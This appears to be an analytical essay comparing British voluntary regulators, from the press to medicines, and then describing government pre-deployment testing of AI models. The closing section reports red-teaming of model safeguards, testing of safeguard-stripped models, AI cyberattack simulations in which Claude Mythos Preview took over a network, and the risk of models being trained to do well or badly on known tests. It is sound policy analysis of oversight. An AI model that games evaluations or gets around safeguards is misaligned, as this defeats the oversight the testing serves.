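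Joining a recognised regulator remained voluntary, so Parliament added a financial incentive in section 40 of the Crime and Courts Act 2013. Suppose a businessman sues a newspaper for libel, each side spends £100,000 on lawyers, and the newspaper wins. Normally the businessman would have to pay most of the newspaper's costs. Under section 40, if the newspaper had not joined a recognised regulator, it would usually have to pay both sides' costs, £200,000, despite winning. If it had joined, it would usually not have to pay the businessman's costs even if it lost. Judges could make an exception if the regulator's arbitration scheme could not have settled the dispute, or if the result would be unjust.

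In the model, section 40 would have raised L, the loss from refusing, for every publisher that expected to be sued. The courts might then have acted as gatekeeper for the press, as the banks did for the Takeover Panel.

### Why section 40 never took effect

Section 40 needed a minister's order to come into force, and no minister ever signed one. It would also have had little effect until a regulator was recognised, and the first, Impress, gained recognition in October 2016. Impress got most of its money from a charity linked to Max Mosley, who had won a privacy case against the *News of the World*. National newspapers did not want to join a body with such a backer. They campaigned hard against section 40 when the government consulted on it that winter, and the Conservatives promised in their 2017 manifesto to repeal it. Parliament repealed it in the Media Act 2024.

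Most large publishers had meanwhile joined IPSO, which replaced the PCC in 2014 and has never sought recognition. *The Guardian* and the *Financial Times* joined neither IPSO nor Impress and handled complaints themselves. The Press Recognition Panel's *PRP launches Call for Information on the effectiveness and independence of press* (2026) still listed Impress as the approved regulator, but Impress's members are mostly small publishers.

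Publishers argue that newspapers investigate the politicians who would create or amend any state-backed system, and that a government able to change the terms of recognition could reward friendly coverage. Meyer told the Inquiry that self-regulation was the only form of regulation consistent with free expression. Dinnage (2026), in *Why Hugh Grant is the last person Burnham should listen to*, made a similar argument against Grant's campaign for tighter rules, which he called censorship. Section 40 gave publishers a particularly good example, because under it a local newspaper could have printed a true story, won in court and still faced ruin.

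Leveson found it simplistic to equate liberty with self-regulation, as Meyer did. The Recognition Panel judges regulators and never sees articles before publication. Publishers were also not unanimous, since editors at *The Independent*, the *Financial Times* and *The Guardian* had been willing to consider some role for statute. The free-expression argument is strong against section 40, which could penalise a newspaper for accurate reporting. It is a much weaker argument for letting editors write the code or publishers control the budget, because a regulator can be independent of the industry without help from the state.

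### IPSO's powers and its record

Unlike the PCC, IPSO can open a "standards investigation" into a publisher and impose fines of up to £1m. Its members also sign contracts, which they renewed in 2019 for another five years, according to *IPSO*, published by Hacked Off, a group that campaigns for tighter press regulation.

Critics think the old design survived in IPSO. Ramsay and Barnett (2021) compared IPSO's founding documents with the plan that Leveson had rejected and found three-quarters of the plan's 84 components in IPSO's rules. The industry had weakened some of them, including the definition of the "systemic failure" that would justify an investigation or a fine.

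IPSO had never used either power by May 2026, according to the Press Recognition Panel's *PRP publishes updated review of IPSO's complaints process* (2026), which also gives these complaint figures.

| Year | Complaints rejected or assessed | Investigated | Upheld at a hearing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 7,876 | 364 | 52 |
| 2024 | 6,524 | 307 | 43 |
| 2025 | 6,284 | 364 | 53 |

IPSO reported a "favourable outcome" for complainants in 68% of its investigations in 2025, but that figure covers only the complaints it chose to investigate. Upheld complaints and settlements made up less than 4% of all the complaints it received. The Recognition Panel has an interest in this dispute, since it oversees the system that IPSO's members decline to join. The unused powers are better evidence than the low rate, which isn't damning by itself because the ASA formally upholds complaints against only about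 1% of the adverts people complain about.

Commentators have offered two explanations for them. IPSO's rules require a publisher's breaches to be "serious and systemic" before an investigation can begin, and Sparkes and Chivers (2026), in *Untrusted and unaccountable*, argue that either serious or systemic breaches should be enough. The media lawyer Wragg (2019), in *The Times, IPSO and the mystery of the systematic breaches sanction*, also blames the wording, but he thinks too that a fine could only endanger IPSO's existence. Contracts only delay this danger, because a publisher that has paid a large fine can decline to renew.

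IPSO's defenders reply that the threat of a standards investigation can work even if IPSO never opens one. Press Gazette reported that Sir Joseph Pilling, who reviewed IPSO in 2016, found publishers "very concerned" about these investigations and convinced that one would start soon. He thought investigations should be exceptional. According to IPSO, a second review, by the former civil servant Sir Bill Jeffrey, concluded that the regulator was "operating independently".

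*The Jewish Chronicle* is the hardest case for that defence. Press Gazette's *Jewish Chronicle faces calls to be first subject IPSO standards investigation* reports that IPSO upheld nine accuracy complaints against the weekly, at least in part, over three years. IPSO required staff to take training, and in 2023 the paper created a managing editor post to address concerns about its standards. InPublishing reported that in September 2024 the paper removed several articles about the war in Gaza after reports that a freelance contributor had made them up. The paper then hired more staff and introduced checks on new freelancers. Press Gazette reported that IPSO decided an investigation was "not appropriate at this time" and that it would monitor the paper.

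The changes at the paper suggest IPSO's quieter methods had some effect, although they came too late to stop the articles. The Takeover Panel also rarely punished offenders, but firms had seen it cold-shoulder someone in 1992 and make Guinness pay compensation. Publishers told Pilling in 2016 that an IPSO investigation was inevitable, but ten years later there has not been one, and they have presumably become less afraid. IPSO may have kept its members partly because it has never done anything that would make them want to leave.

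Pressure on IPSO rose again in August 2026 after the death of Jason Arday, a former Cambridge professor who had faced accusations of plagiarism. The media had run 249 articles about him in 22 days, 188 of them after he resigned. The university that awarded his doctorate had investigated and concluded that he had not plagiarised. More than 50 MPs and peers asked IPSO for a full investigation of the coverage (Barber, 2026, *More than 50 MPs and peers call for press regulator to investigate*). Wragg argued in *Professor Arday, IPSO, and the press* that it would happen again unless politicians acted.

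In September the culture secretary, Lisa Nandy, said the government was "not neutral" on protecting the public (Taylor, 2026, *Nandy says UK Government is 'not neutral' amid press regulation call*). Before 2024 a minister could have brought in the costs penalty by signing an order. Nandy would now need a new Act of Parliament, and newspapers would have months to campaign against it.

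## What separates the bodies that lasted from those that were replaced

The Takeover Panel and the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) kept their authority for decades, while the press has had four regulators since 1953. The table lists seven conditions that might explain the difference. The Panel's entries cover the years before Parliament gave it legal powers.

| Condition | Takeover Panel, 1968–2006 | ASA | Press regulators |
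|---|---|---|---|
| Gatekeepers who can exclude an offender | Yes: banks and brokers | Mostly: media owners and platforms, but nobody for a firm's own website | No |
| Coverage of large firms | Every bidder that the Code covers | Every advertiser, whether or not it agreed | Most publishers, but for most of the period any of them could leave |
| Funding that members cannot withhold | Yes, in later years: a small charge on large share trades | Mostly: a levy that hides who pays | No |
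| Firms gain when rivals comply | Yes: advisers profit from an orderly market | Yes: a misleading advert takes customers from honest firms | Partly: editors gain if rivals hold back, but a scoop pays at once |
| Speed of rulings | Days or weeks, during the bid | A target of 23 weeks for formal investigations of misleading adverts | After publication |
| Legal backstop | Indirect, through City firms' licences and listings | None until 1988 | None |
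| Believable threat of legislation | In the late 1960s, then faint | In 1962 and 1974 | Repeated since 1952, but never carried out |

A condition was not necessary if a body lasted without it, and not sufficient if a body failed despite having it. Speed was not necessary, because the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) is slow and has survived. Speed is probably helpful in general and essential only where breaking the rules brings a quick gain, as in a takeover bid. A legal backstop also looks helpful rather than necessary, since the ASA lasted 26 years without one.

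The threat of legislation fails the second test. Newspapers faced it more often than advertisers or the City did, and their regulators still lost authority. But all three industries set up or strengthened a regulator when a law seemed possible, so a threat may be necessary to get firms to start regulating themselves.

That leaves gatekeepers, coverage, secure funding and a gain from rivals' compliance. Both of the lasting bodies had all four, at least for most of their work, and the press regulators had none of them in full. All four look necessary, but three cases are too few to separate their effects, and any one of them might explain the whole difference. They also depend on each other. A firm that cannot trade outside the system has no reason to leave it, so a strong gatekeeper increases coverage and makes the regulator's income safer. Nobody could penalise Northern & Shell for leaving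 the press regulator in 2011, so the regulator lost both coverage and money. This makes gatekeepers the most likely source of the other conditions, but that is an inference from how the conditions interact, and other bodies provide a better test.

### Five more bodies

| Body | Dates | Outcome | Fit with the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fundraising Standards Board | 2007–2016 | Another non-statutory regulator replaced it | Good |
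| General Insurance Standards Council | 2000–2005 | A statutory regulator replaced it | Unclear |
| Banking Code | 1992–2009 | A statutory regulator took over most of it | Poor on coverage |
| Prescription Medicines Code of Practice Authority | Since 1993 | Continues | Poor on gatekeepers and speed |
| British Board of Film Classification | Since 1912 | Continues | Good, but with legal help throughout |

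#### Charity fundraising

The Fundraising Standards Board handled complaints about how charities ask for money. Five years after its launch, its members raised around half of the UK's voluntary income, according to UK Fundraising's *Hodgson review of Charities Act calls for stronger self-regulation* (2012). Members' subscriptions funded the Board, and the fundraisers' own professional body wrote the code it applied.

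In 2015, after the *Daily Mail* and *Mail on Sunday* reported on some charities' fundraising methods, ministers commissioned a review from Sir Stuart Etherington, who ran an umbrella body for charities. He found that relying on members for money "creates perverse incentives", as Civil Society's *Etherington Review recommends new regulator to replace FRSB and IoF Standards Committee* (2015) reported. The government accepted all his recommendations 11 days after he published them, according to UK Fundraising's *Cabinet Office accepts all recommendations of Etherington review of fundraising self-regulation*.

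Etherington's plan for a successor addressed three of the conditions in the table. The new regulator would judge every charity that raised funds, whether or not it had signed up. A voluntary levy on about 2,000 charities with large fundraising budgets would pay for it, but a charity that did not cooperate would attract the attention of a statutory regulator. In *Trustees of charities must fulfil their responsibilities* (2016), MPs on the Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee called the plan the "last chance" for self-regulation.

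#### General insurance

In 1998 the Treasury decided that insurance brokers no longer needed the statutory scheme they had worked under since 1977, and asked the industry to regulate itself. The General Insurance Standards Council (GISC) opened in July 2000 and regulated about 6,000 firms, according to its *GISC is no longer in operation* (2005).

GISC tried to use its own members as gatekeepers. Beveridge, the council's head of membership, explained the plan to lawyers in 2001 in *GISC*. Rule F42 allowed members to deal only with intermediaries who had applied to join by September of that year and been accepted by the end of December. A travel agent that sold holiday insurance would therefore have had to join or find an insurer outside the scheme, and few large insurers were likely to be outside it.

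The Office of Fair Trading accepted the rules, but the brokers' institute and the travel agents' association appealed under the Competition Act 1998. They won on 17 September 2001, according to the Competition Appeal Tribunal's *Judgment on Costs*. Insurance Age's *GISC* predicted that losing the rule would leave the council "floundering".

Nobody can know whether GISC would have recovered. Insurance Age's *Making and keeping New Year's regulations* explained that a European directive required member states to regulate insurance intermediaries by statute. The Financial Services Authority (FSA), then the statutory regulator for finance, took over in January 2005. The directive would have ended GISC with or without Rule F42, so the case is a poor test of whether a regulator needs gatekeepers. It is better evidence that competition law can stop firms from acting as gatekeepers. The City's trade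 associations had agreed to shun offenders in 1968, thirty years before Parliament passed the Act that the brokers used.

#### The Banking Code

The Banking Code told banks how to treat their customers. It dated from 1992, and a standards board had enforced it since 1999 (BBC News, 2008). Its coverage of retail banking was very broad, although few British branches of other European banks subscribed. That coverage was not enough for the code to survive.

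CMS's *Retail banking the demise of self regulation* sets out the FSA's reasons for replacing self-regulation. The standards board could not fine banks. It relied on publicity instead, which was weak because few journalists paid attention. The Code also had no strong general duty to treat customers fairly. An independent reviewer examined the Code periodically, but the banks' trade bodies had the final say. The Financial Services Consumer Panel's *Regulating Retail Banking Conduct of Business* complained that these bodies had rejected a fairness principle and a requirement to warn savers before a bonus rate ended.

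A European directive also mattered here. It was about to make the FSA responsible for payments, and the FSA thought it sensible to supervise the rest of the everyday relationship between banks and customers. Its rules took effect on 1 November 2009 (FSA (2009)). The standards board survived in a smaller role, with a new name and a voluntary lending code, according to Mondaq's *BBA publishes update on new lending code*.

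The absence of a serious penalty fits the explanation, but hold-outs and exits had little to do with the outcome. The Code lost its main job because a statutory regulator was already doing part of the work and had good reasons to want the rest.

#### Prescription medicines

The Prescription Medicines Code of Practice Authority (PMCPA) judges complaints about how drug companies promote medicines to doctors. The industry's trade body, the Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry (ABPI), wrote the code in 1958 and set up the PMCPA in 1993. The PMCPA's survival is the hardest to explain by gatekeepers, because none of its sanctions involves getting others to refuse an offender's business. It can audit a company, reprimand it publicly or make it correct a claim, and the ABPI can suspend or expel the company.

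A public authority backs up the Prescription Medicines Code of Practice Authority (PMCPA). If a company rejects the PMCPA's jurisdiction, the complaint goes to the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), according to the PMCPA's *Annual Report 2025*. The MHRA has civil and criminal sanctions, so a company gains little by refusing the PMCPA's oversight. But the MHRA prefers to leave complaints to the industry's system and step in only for serious cases or if that system fails, according to the PMCPA's *How we fit with other regulatory bodies*.

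The ABPI's suspension of Novo Nordisk in 2023 tested this arrangement. According to the ABPI, the company lost its place on the board and in working groups for two years but remained subject to the code. The MHRA opened its own review, in what its spokesperson called an "incredibly rare" situation (Endpoints News' *Novo Nordisk remains under UK scrutiny as MHRA conducts its own review*). The ABPI restored the company's membership after audits found sustained improvement. A press regulator that suspended a newspaper would have lost both the newspaper's subscription and the right to judge its conduct.

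The PMCPA's funding is also fairly secure. ABPI members must pay a levy, which raised £1.2m in 2025, and companies that lost cases paid another £1.6m in charges. But the PMCPA is very slow to rule on complaints, taking an average of 52 weeks for those made in 2024 and 60 weeks for those made in 2023.

A voluntary body's survival is weak evidence that companies follow its rules. Zetterqvist, Merlo and Mulinari (2015), in *Complaints, Complainants, and Rulings Regarding Drug Promotion in the United Kingdom*, counted 597 British cases between 2004 and 2012 in which a company had broken the code, more than one a week. The charges came to about 0.005% of sales. Only two of the 933 complaints came from the PMCPA's own monitoring, compared with 430 of 916 under the equivalent Swedish scheme. *Pharmaceutical Industry Off-label Promotion and Self-regulation*, which covers almost the same years, found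 that many companies had repeatedly broken the rules against promoting medicines for unlicensed uses.

A critic could say that the PMCPA has lasted because it demands so little of the industry. The number of breaches is ambiguous evidence, since a stricter regulator would also find more of them, but the charges and the lack of monitoring support the criticism. The MHRA may not be watching closely for failure either. When asked what criteria it used to decide whether self-regulation was failing, it replied that it held none (MHRA's *FOI 23/726* (2023)).

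Companies seem to value the code as a check on each other. They made 26% of the British complaints that Zetterqvist and her colleagues counted. In Canada, competitors made 40 of 47 complaints under two similar codes over ten years, according to *Complaints about Violations of Voluntary and Pharmaceutical Industry-Run Medicine Promotion Codes*. By 2025 competitors accounted for only nine of the 100 complaints that the PMCPA took forward. They may care less than they used to, but companies in Britain must try to settle disputes between themselves before complaining, so the British figures leave out any breach they settled privately.

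#### Films

The British Board of Film Classification is the oldest of the five. The film industry founded it in 1912 as the British Board of Film Censors, and distributors pay it to classify their films. Local councils license cinemas, and they normally require a cinema to show only films that the Board or the council itself has classified. A distributor without a certificate will therefore struggle to get its film into cinemas. Councils can overrule the Board, but they rarely do. The Video Recordings Act 1984 made classification a legal requirement for most videos, and ministers gave the job to the Board.

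The Board has a gatekeeper whose power comes from the law, so we cannot use its history to separate the effect of having a gatekeeper from the effect of legal power. It also rules before the public sees the film, so a distributor cannot profit from a breach while the Board decides.

### What the five cases change

The medicines case suggests that voluntary oversight lasts only if a firm that refuses to comply expects to lose something it needs. A private gatekeeper can impose that loss, but it isn't strictly necessary, because a public authority that is ready to take the case can impose it too. All four lasting bodies had one or the other. The Fundraising Standards Board and the press regulators had neither, and GISC lost its gatekeepers before they could start work.

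Coverage is clearly not enough, since the Banking Code had it and was still replaced. It may still be necessary, because every body that lasted could judge large firms or had a public authority to judge those that refused. A body can survive slow rulings, as the PMCPA and the ASA have.

Industry control of the rules does not distinguish the bodies that lasted from those that were replaced. Critics of the fundraising, banking and press regulators all blamed it, and they may well be right that it weakened the rules. But practitioners also wrote the codes for takeovers, advertising and medicines, and those systems lasted.

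European law complicates the comparison. Directives led to statutory powers for the Panel, the closure of GISC and a much smaller role for the banking board, while the medicines code survived alongside British law based on a directive. The Panel had the government's support in its negotiations and had been obeyed for decades, whereas GISC was 14 months old when it lost its most important rule. A good record may have helped the Panel to keep its work when the law changed, though the wording of each directive must have mattered too.

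### Rival explanations

Close personal ties may help to start a voluntary regime, but they explain little about which regimes last. The City was a small club in which bankers knew each other and a bad reputation was ruinous, and this probably made the 1968 agreement easier to reach. But the same people had ignored the *Notes* of 1959, which carried no penalty, when the club was at least as close. The Panel also kept its authority for two decades after the City opened up to large foreign banks in 1986. Newspaper editors and proprietors were a small club too, and Northern & Shell gave this as a reason for leaving. The ASA, meanwhile, regulates thousands of businesses that have no personal ties to one another.

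Public scandal is a more serious rival explanation. Phone hacking led to the end of the Press Complaints Commission, and newspaper reports about charities quickly led to the end of the Fundraising Standards Board. On this view, the regulators that survived were lucky to avoid a story the public cared about. The medicines regulator deals with technical claims made to doctors, which rarely become front-page news.

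The Guinness affair was one of the biggest financial scandals of the 1980s and ended with prison sentences, yet the Panel survived it and made the company pay compensation. Scandal also played no obvious part in the end of GISC. A weak regulator can also make a scandal worse, as the press regulator did over phone hacking. Scandals therefore explain when a weak regulator falls better than they explain why it was weak. They still matter more than the table of conditions implies, because a regulator with the same weaknesses in an industry with fewer scandals might have carried on for years.

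An industry's political power seems to affect whether a law replaces its voluntary arrangements, while penalties for refusing seem to affect whether firms obey the body in charge. Ministers' fear of newspapers probably helped keep the press free of a statutory regulator, but it did not make publishers respect the regulators they had. The banks lost most of their Code in 2009, a year after the government rescued several of them, when few politicians wanted to be seen defending them. Insurance brokers had less influence to begin with. Drug companies may have benefited from both power and penalties, so their case does not help separate the two effects.

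### The trouble with famous cases

People study the Takeover Panel because it was unusually successful and the press regulators because they failed publicly. Choosing cases by their outcome can create a pattern where none exists. Suppose Britain had 40 voluntary regulators, 20 with gatekeepers and 20 without, and half of each group lasted. Gatekeepers would have made no difference, but a historian who picked two well-known survivors from the first group and one well-known failure from the second would find that every regulator with a gatekeeper lasted and the one without did not.

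The five extra cases reduce this problem but don't solve it, because they too are bodies that were covered in reports and news stories. A trade association's code that members quietly stopped following in 1975, or a scheme that collapsed before it opened, would be much harder to find. Obscure successes are missing as well.

A body that survives for other reasons has more time to collect supporters and legal powers, which can then look like the cause of its survival. The ASA was already well established when it gained its backstop, and the film board was 72 when Parliament gave it a role in classifying videos. The order of events reduces this doubt in two cases, because the supposed cause came first. The advertising levy came just before the ASA's recovery, and the City agreed its penalty before the Panel had any track record.

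A fairer test would list every self-regulatory body founded in a given decade, record which features each had in its first year, and follow them all, including those with uneventful histories. The conclusions here rest on eight hand-picked cases, so they are closer to informed guesses than to measured effects.

### A checklist

An outsider could check each of these conditions without relying on the regulator's opinion of itself. The list runs roughly from the best supported to the least.

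1. A firm that refuses to comply soon loses something it needs. Look for a named gatekeeper or public authority that has agreed to act, and for at least one occasion when it did.
2. Any agreement between competitors to shun offenders is safe under competition law.
3. The regulator, or an authority behind it, can still judge a large firm that leaves or never joins.
4. No single firm can do much damage to the regulator's budget by withholding money.
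5. Firms complain about their rivals' breaches, or can show that those breaches cost them business.
6. The regulator looks for breaches itself, and rules on them before the offender has collected most of the profit.
7. If the regime depends on a threat of legislation, ministers have published a bill or set a deadline, and have the votes to pass a law.

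## How voluntary pre-deployment testing works

AISI and CAISI have published a good deal about the risks they study but much less about the terms on which developers let them test models before release.

### One test from start to finish

A developer that plans to release a new model has probably already signed an agreement with the institute, because these agreements cover a continuing relationship. CAISI's agreements, for example, allow testing before and after release, as well as other research, according to NIST.

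The developer then gives the testers access, often to a different version from the one customers will get. NIST reports that developers frequently supply CAISI with models whose safeguards they have reduced or removed. Safeguards are the training and filters that make a model refuse dangerous requests. If a model refuses to help with a cyberattack, the testers learn that the safeguards worked that time, but not what the model could do for someone who got around them. They can learn that by testing a version without safeguards. Tests on the normal version show how hard the safeguards are to get around.

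Early access leaves more time to fix problems, but the developer may keep improving the model, so the released version can be more capable than the one the testers saw. The public rarely learns how many days testers get. The clearest figure is in an American executive order of June 2026, which provides for up to 30 days with some models. Once built, tests can run quickly. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* reports that AISI carried out 122 runs in four days in July 2026. Designing the tests and interpreting the results presumably took much longer.

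AISI focuses on security risks. In a letter to MPs about the institute's new name, Kyle (2025), then technology secretary, listed chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. CAISI also focuses mainly on national security. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology argued in 2023 that only governments can run some of these tests, because the tests require very sensitive knowledge. A company would struggle to judge whether a model's answer could help a weapons programme if the facts needed to check it were secret. CAISI's agreements therefore allow testing in classified settings, and experts from other agencies can take part.

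After the tests, the AI Security Institute (AISI) tells the developer what it found and suggests ways to reduce the risk. The AI minister told Parliament in March that AISI had found a large number of vulnerabilities in developers' models (Narayan 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). The developer can choose whether to fix them. Ministers and officials also use the results, so a test can be worth doing even if the developer changes nothing. AISI tracks how fast models are improving at cyberattacks so that governments can prepare, and it works with bodies such as the National Cyber Security Centre, which advises businesses.

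AISI publishes some results, but the government will not list the models it tests. In January 2026 an MP asked whether AISI had received the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta before their release, as it had with Google DeepMind's Gemini 3. Narayan replied that the government does not give "a running commentary" on the models being tested. Outsiders therefore often cannot tell whether a developer has skipped a test, and an unreported refusal does not harm the developer's reputation.

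The developer then decides whether to go ahead in June. AISI can advise against a release but has no authority to stop one. The American order expressly avoids creating any licensing or advance approval system.

### From the Bletchley summit to AISI's memoranda

The British arrangement began at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Companies including OpenAI and Google DeepMind voluntarily agreed to let government institutes test new models before release, according to the Jersey Evening Post's *UK and US to partner on safety testing AI models*. The governments involved were to build their own testing capacity and could each take their own approach to regulation, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. They also hoped to develop shared testing standards later. The agreement thus left most of the practical questions to each institute and developer.

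Access was incomplete from the start, and by 2024 MPs were asking the government to identify any developer that had refused it (Rowe, in *MPs on AI*).

Britain and the United States signed a memorandum in April 2024 to develop tests together. The US Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety* presented it as a way of carrying out the Bletchley commitments. The two countries' AI safety institutes would share information, exchange staff and run joint tests. In an early account of its work, the AI Security Institute reported that it had published results for four large language models, carried out several pre-deployment tests and begun to put joint testing into practice.

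AISI also signs memoranda of understanding with individual developers. These usually record what both sides intend to do and are not enforceable in court. Google DeepMind announced an expanded one in December 2025. *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025) described it as focused on "foundational security and safety research". A research partnership gives both sides a reason to keep working together between releases. It also gives AISI something to lose if it annoys the developer, even though the government funds it.

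Ministers have given only a rough count of the models AISI has tested. Narayan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, told Parliament in October that AISI had tested over 30 models since its foundation, some before release and some after. Six months later, Narayan again gave the total as over 30. AISI had tested more models in between, so the figure is a poor guide to how fast it tests them. The figure also does not show what share of new models AISI tests before release.

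### What AISI found in Claude Mythos Preview

In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI reported that they had let both AISI and CAISI test their models' safeguards, according to Whittaker in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*. The companies gave the testers unusually deep access to their systems for red-teaming, in which testers deliberately attack a system to find its weak points. The work was closer to a joint engineering project than to a pre-release exam. Its stated aims were to inform governments and to help the developers strengthen their security.

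AISI's test of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, shows more clearly how a single evaluation works. AISI published this evaluation without CAISI. It set the model self-contained hacking puzzles and simulated attacks that required many steps in a row. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports continued improvement on the puzzles and significant improvement on the simulated attacks.

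The Decoder reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the main simulation, a 32-step attack on an imaginary company's network. AISI estimated that the attack would take human experts about 20 hours.

| Measure | Mythos Preview | Next best model, Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Average steps completed, out of 32 | 22 | 16 |
| Complete takeovers of the network | 3 in 10 attempts | None |

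AISI compared the models at different token budgets, which limit how much text a model can process in one attempt. A model that runs out of budget halfway through may look less capable than it is, so for this kind of test the token budget matters as much as testing time. The number of days AISI had the model before the announcement does not appear to be public.

AISI later tested a newer version of the model, which completed the same simulation in six of ten attempts and a second simulation, which no model had solved before, in three of ten (Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). The rise from three to six on the first simulation is weak evidence of improvement by itself, because two equally good versions would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time. Success on the second simulation is stronger evidence. These results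 came about a month after the first ones, so a single test before release can soon be out of date.

It is hard to say whether the first test changed anything. Anthropic kept Mythos from the general public because it could find weaknesses in software, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (2026). That was a major restriction, but Anthropic made the decision itself and had its own evidence of what the model could do, so outsiders cannot tell whether AISI's results influenced it. A minister told the House of Lords in June that AISI had used its early access to Mythos and a related model, Fable, to identify risks in advance (Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). This is evidence that the British government learned something, but not that Anthropic changed the model in response.

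AISI calls its evaluations an imperfect measure of real-world impact. A simulated network lets researchers compare models fairly, but real companies may have defenders who notice an intruder and respond. On the other hand, real attackers can combine a model with their own skills and may keep trying for months.

### The American agreements and their renegotiation

The American institute signed its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024 under President Biden. The Trump administration kept the arrangement and renegotiated both agreements to reflect its own priorities, as MeriTalk reported. NIST cites directives from the commerce secretary and the administration's AI Action Plan, but does not say which terms changed.

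The renegotiation is some evidence that the agreements are durable, because they survived a change of president and two companies stayed in them when they could have left. It also shows that a government can change the purpose of the testing.

On 5 May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed similar agreements, bringing the number of developers with agreements to five. By then the commerce secretary had made CAISI the industry's main contact in government for testing commercial AI. Evaluators from other agencies can give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, which CAISI convenes.

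CAISI's total of more than 40 evaluations is not comparable with AISI's total of more than 30 models, since an institute can evaluate one model several times. CAISI's figure also includes assessments after release, but it still suggests that the agreements lead to regular work. Some of the advanced models CAISI had tested were still unreleased when it gave the figure, so developers were sharing at least some models before release.

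### A cyber-testing framework that the public cannot read

Less than a month after the May agreements, President Trump ordered a separate scheme for models that might be especially good at hacking. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of 2 June, gave officials 60 days to design it with developers. It works as follows:

1. Officials develop classified tests of a model's hacking ability and set a threshold.
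2. A developer can ask the government whether a model under development reaches the threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American electronic intelligence agency, decides.
3. If the model does reach it, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences before everyone else gets the model.

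The 30-day limit was a compromise between an earlier draft, which allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials, who pushed for 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The final order also added the commerce secretary, acting through NIST, CAISI's parent agency, to the list of officials to consult, which the draft had not done. But it gave the main responsibility to the Treasury and the security departments. The NSA decides which models are dangerous enough for this scheme, although CAISI may be the industry's main contact for testing.

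Officials finished the framework on time. On 3 August the White House confirmed that it was complete but would not disclose its contents (Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*). The tests and thresholds are classified, though the framework itself is not. An official did not immediately explain how the government would measure hacking ability or report the results (Rozen (2026), in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). The White House had still not published the framework on 10 September, according to CBS News (2026).

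There is a reasonable case for keeping the tests secret. A developer that knew the questions could train its model to do well or badly on them, and a foreign government could learn which kinds of attack American officials feared most. The case for keeping the procedure secret is much weaker, because a list of who receives a model, how long they may keep it and how they report problems would help an attacker very little.

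Secrecy also means that developers have unequal access to the White House's framework. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reviewed a draft, but the White House largely left out open-source developers, who publish their models for anyone to download (Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*). Early testing is arguably most valuable for downloadable models, because a developer cannot recall one after release. Small developers that have never seen the procedure may not know how to take part, and outsiders cannot check whether large developers have taken part. A coalition of groups from the left and the right wanted the White House to publish the framework.

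### The September Accord

Trump and executives of six companies signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). Under the Accord, companies check their own models and hire outsiders to check those checks. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, each company should have four layers of control:

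- controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and after release, including cyber, biological and chemical risks and any unintended access to computer systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems they reveal
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them

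The Accord originally had no deadlines. The White House published the dates below after a meeting with the companies on 3 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

| What each company should have by then | Deadline |
|---|---|
| An in-house safety team | 31 December 2026 |
| An outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| A public plan and timetable for technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
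| Minimum standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| A compliance review by the independent board committee (an aim only) | 31 January 2027 |

Most of these promises are easy to verify, such as whether a company has an auditor by New Year's Eve. But the audit itself has no deadline. The auditor is also due a month before the minimum standards, so there may be little to audit against at first. The promise about the board is weaker than the rest because the companies "will aim" to have the committee meet, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

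None of the four layers requires a company to give a model to AISI or CAISI. The Accord's signatories were Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which the White House now lists under SpaceX. Meta and Nvidia were not among the five developers with CAISI agreements in May. Microsoft had a CAISI agreement but did not sign the Accord.

Trump called the Accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. The signatories accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense, and agreed to meet regularly to set common standards. The Accord resembles the City of London's unenforced *Notes* of 1959, except that it has outside auditors and dates, which should at least make it easier to see when a company has done nothing.

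### What the agreements leave out

None of these arrangements requires developers to submit a model. AISI tests "in voluntary collaboration" with developers, in Narayan's words, and the American order describes what developers "would be able to" do. Withholding a model is harder to justify for a company that has signed an agreement than for one that has made no promise.

Voluntary testing also has no published pass mark. The secret threshold in the American framework determines which models the government wants to see early, and exceeding it does not mean a model has failed. Unlike the British Board of Film Classification, the testers do not issue certificates. AISI has good reason to avoid them for now, since it describes model evaluation as a new and rapidly evolving science, and a certificate based on an immature test could falsely reassure people. But without a pass mark or certificate,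 a developer and a tester can disagree about whether the same result shows that a model is safe enough, and they have no agreed way to settle it.

The testers cannot delay a release either, even if they find a serious problem on the last day. The 30 days in the American framework is a maximum, so a developer that offers two days still complies. Governments have other legal powers, such as the export controls the White House used against Anthropic's Fable in June 2026, but these are separate from the testing agreements and do not depend on a test result.

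The largest omission may be models that a company uses only internally. The Bletchley scheme covered testing before release, and the American framework counts its 30 days back from the date when trusted partners get the model, so there is no such date for a model the company never shares. Developers can still volunteer such models for testing, and CAISI's work on unreleased ones shows that some do.

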